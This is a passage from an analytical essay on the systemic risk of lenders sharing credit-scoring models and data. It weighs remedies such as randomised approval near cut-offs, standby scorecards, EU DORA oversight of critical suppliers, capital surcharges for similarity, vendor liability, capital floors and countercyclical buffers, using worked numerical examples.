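None of these methods helps with borrowers who are missing from the data. Suppose one reliable borrower in 10,000 lives on royalties, and a model can't recognize such people as reliable unless it has learned from at least one of them. A random sample of 10,000 loans has a 37% chance of including none. If it includes none, every model trained on it may reject all such borrowers, whether three lenders use the sample or 30. With 50,000 loans, the chance of including none falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases like this, no training method can replace the extra data.

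Even a credit dataset five times as large won't include people whom lenders have always refused. Filling that gap requires data from another source, such as rent payments, bank-account records or a trial of lending to these people.

Recessions can be missing from the shared records in the same way. This gap is more dangerous for the financial system, and dividing the records can't help with it either.

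A shared foundation model can also contain a gap that later training doesn't fix. Suppose one in ten foundation models would make a lender misjudge everyone who lives on royalties. The chance that three lenders all misjudge these people is 0.1% if each picks a foundation model at random, and 10% if they share one.

A rule that counts vendors but ignores data could therefore allow a serious shared weakness. Ten vendors with a tenth of the market each would pass almost any limit on market share, even if all ten had trained their models on the same credit files from the same good years. A more useful rule would require vendors to disclose which records and years they used to train their models.

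*Algorithmic Pluralism* supports looking beyond the number of algorithms. It uses Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that many people must get past to reach an opportunity. A test's flaws do more harm when it is the only way through, so people should have several ways to show their abilities. Borrowers gain another way to qualify when a lender looks at bank-account records, but they may not when a lender applies a second formula to the same credit file.

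If lenders were forced to use separate data, they would lose the shared repayment records that show what an applicant owes to other lenders. Someone could then borrow the same amount from five banks, each of which would think it was the only one. It therefore seems better for lenders to add new sources than to give up shared ones, although new sources such as bank-account records raise privacy concerns.

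### A lottery near the cut-off

Lenders could also keep the same model and make some of their decisions at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose this for things like jobs and medical treatment when there aren't enough for everyone who deserves them. Their main argument is about fairness. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, despite an almost equal claim.

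Suppose there are 250 places for 1,000 applicants. In one version of the proposal, the top 125 get places outright, and the next 250 enter a lottery for the other 125, with better odds for stronger applicants. Each organization runs its own lottery, so someone who loses at one can win at another. In a simulation with more than two organizations, this reduced systemic exclusion by over 20% and made the selected applicants only about 2% less suitable on average.

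Jain and colleagues also tested a lottery on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Without a lottery, 63.3% of the people the models selected stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. The lottery reduced the models' success rate by only 0.8%. One likely reason is that the predictions near the boundary weren't very accurate to begin with.

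In another version, Jain and colleagues retrained the model 11 times on different halves of the data. People selected by all 11 models got a place, and those selected by only some entered the lottery. With one type of model, this reduced the success rate by 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for the same amount of randomness near the boundary.

Credit is different because lenders don't have a fixed number of loans to give out. Suppose all lenders buy the same score and replace a cut-off of 640 with a 50% chance of approval for anyone between 630 and 650. Someone who scores 635, and would previously have been rejected everywhere, now has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one loan with three applications and a 97% chance with five. For people who apply widely, the lottery is almost the same as lowering the cut-off to 630, where the PD on the invented scorecard is 4.5%, compared with 3.2% at 640.

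A lottery also deliberately treats people with identical files differently, and a lender would find it awkward to tell an applicant that they had lost a draw. Jain and colleagues argue that a strict ranking is also unfair to people just below the line, because it treats uncertain predictions as certain. But their argument is weaker for loans than for kidneys, because a borrower who can't repay may be worse off than if the lender had refused.

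The lottery does little for financial stability. If the shared model's PDs are all too low, they stay too low however the lender picks among applicants near the cut-off. The lottery does produce repayment records for people whom every lender would otherwise refuse, and vendors could use these records to correct the score. But the lender that makes the loans bears any losses, while its competitors share the benefit, so few lenders would run a large lottery unless someone paid them or required them to.

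### A second model on standby

A lender could also keep a second model tested and ready in case the first one fails. A simple scorecard based on the lender's own records might be enough. It would probably be less accurate in normal times, but it wouldn't depend on a vendor, and older statistical methods sometimes hold up better than machine learning when conditions change.

A lender can switch to a standby model during an outage, but the standby can't help with wrong estimates unless someone notices them. The lender would therefore benefit more from running both models on every application. If the vendor's model puts new borrowers' average probability of default at 2% and the scorecard puts it at 3%, the lender won't know which is right, but it will have a reason to investigate before it makes another year's loans. This check won't work if both models were trained on data from the same years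 of low defaults.

Requiring a second model would cost small lenders the most relative to their size. If maintaining and testing one costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.002% of the loans of a lender with $10 billion outstanding, but 0.4% for a lender with $50 million, which could be a large part of its profit. Small lenders could share a standby model, which would make them more alike only in an emergency. A supervisor could also exempt them, but they are the lenders most likely to buy the same model.

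### Rules for critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already lets the three European financial supervisors designate technology suppliers that banks depend on as critical and oversee them directly. They published the first list of 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data-center and network companies and providers of finance-specific technology. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, these companies can now face audits, incident-reporting requirements and possibly on-site inspections.

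The DORA list of third-party suppliers may soon include AI companies. *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported on 2 December that European supervisors expect these companies to come under direct DORA oversight. The supervisors' power over foreign suppliers is less clear. The list includes some EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Britain had not designated any suppliers under its similar regime as of April 2026.

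These rules mainly address outages and other service failures, which are common enough to matter. Walker (2026) reports in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report. But Cecchetti and colleagues point out that DORA is designed to keep services running, without accounting for the systemic risks that suppliers create.

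Cecchetti and colleagues also say that DORA applies only to suppliers' cloud services, but that reading seems too narrow. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), a notice from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, says that the designated companies' services range from core infrastructure to business and data services. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* counts software and data analytics among the services covered. A large vendor of credit scores could therefore be designated, but the supervisors would probably still focus more on whether its scores arrive reliably than on whether they predict default.

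The 2022 Equifax error is a borderline case, because an audit of how the company tested software changes might have prevented it. Such an audit is much less likely to catch a model that works as its developers intended but underestimates every borrower's probability of default, and there is no incident to report until the borrowers default.

DORA could still help identify shared models because financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* explains that the supervisors used these registers to choose the 19 suppliers. Supervisors could also use the registers to see which lenders buy from the same score vendor. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes the European Banking Authority's guidelines on suppliers of services other than technology,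 but these concern how each firm manages its own suppliers.

### Making banks pay for similarity

A supervisor could make banks that use shared models hold more capital instead of banning the models. A bank could then keep a shared model if its accuracy was worth the extra cost. After the 2008 crisis, the IMF (2010) described a capital surcharge that depends on how much an institution adds to systemic risk and on its own probability of getting into trouble.

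Suppose eight of ten equal banks use one model and the other two each have their own. Each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and different models' errors are unrelated. The variance of the system's error is then 0.66. Each of the eight banks contributes 0.08, and each of the other two contributes 0.01. If the surcharge depended only on this contribution, a bank using the shared model would pay eight times as much as either of the other two, although all ten banks are equally risky on their own.

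Such a surcharge could reward a bank for using a bad model. Suppose one of the two independent banks has a model with a typical error of 1.5 points. That bank would still contribute only about 0.02 to the variance, but the chance that its defaults exceed the forecast by more than 2 points would be 9%, compared with 2.3% for the others. This is the regulator's dilemma again, and it shows why the IMF's version also takes the bank's own risk into account.

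The main practical difficulty is measuring how similar the banks' errors are. Having every lender assess the same panel of applicants would help, but banks could manipulate the results if their capital requirements depended on them. Like other bank capital rules, the surcharge also wouldn't apply to online lenders that take no deposits, so online lenders that share a model would have an advantage.

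Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require more capital from a bank whose use or oversight of AI they consider imprudent. This wouldn't penalize similarity itself, because a bank can use the same model as everyone else and manage it carefully. They acknowledge that addressing model uniformity and the concentration of AI suppliers may require fundamental changes to bank regulation.

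Overall, though, their report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee concludes that existing tools are probably sufficient if authorities adjust them. Many of its proposals concern financial markets. One is to strengthen circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. The report also recommends labels on financial products that use AI, tests of whether institutions understand the AI they use, and more staff and computing resources for supervisors. None of these proposals would require lenders to use different models.

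The report's most relevant proposal for shared errors is that AI suppliers should have "skin in the game", meaning they would bear part of the risk. Suppose lenders have made $10 billion of loans using a supplier's model that predicts 2% will default. If 4% default and lenders lose half of each defaulted loan, they lose $100 million more than forecast. A supplier that had agreed to cover a tenth of this excess would owe $10 million, so it would have a good reason not to underestimate defaults.

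But the vendor would owe money to all its customers in the same year. If it had to cover a much larger share, it might go bankrupt and leave lenders with neither compensation nor a model. Cecchetti and colleagues add that the law would first have to make clear who is responsible when AI causes harm. They also warn that insurers might start selling protection against AI losses, which could move the risk to a few companies outside banking.

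### Capital rules that work whatever the cause

Some capital rules can limit a lending slump even if nobody knows what the lenders have in common. One is a capital floor, a minimum that applies however low a bank's own PDs are. In the earlier example of loans to large companies under the IRB approach, required capital rises by 64%, from 5.6% at a PD of 0.5% in a boom to 9.2% at a PD of 2% in a slump. With a floor of 6.5%, it rises by 42%, so banks have less reason to cut lending.

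The floor also offsets part of an error that all the banks share. If every bank's model estimates the PD at 0.5% when it is really 1%, the banks should hold 7.4% capital, but the formula requires only 5.6%. A floor of 6.5% makes up half the difference.

The drawback is that safer and riskier loans below the floor need the same capital. This gives every bank an incentive to choose the riskier ones, which pay higher interest. A floor can therefore make banks more alike while reducing the harm from their similarity.

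Cecchetti and colleagues also list the countercyclical capital buffer among the existing tools against systemic risk. Authorities make banks hold extra capital in a boom and let them use it in a slump. For example, a bank with $100 of loans that must hold 8% capital plus a 2% buffer needs $10. If it loses $2 and the authorities release the buffer, the remaining $8 is still enough for $100 of loans. Otherwise, the bank has to shrink its loans to $80.

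The German study of lending after Lehman's failure supports this approach, since banks with less capital cut their IRB loans more than other banks. But authorities have to make banks build up the buffer during the boom, when default rates are low and lending looks safe. The extra capital also costs banks money in good years, and they will probably pass some of that cost on to borrowers.

A capital buffer also can't make a bank lend to someone it expects to default. If a shared model doubles its estimate of the furniture maker's PD, and the new estimate is above every bank's cut-off, the banks will refuse the loan however much capital they have.
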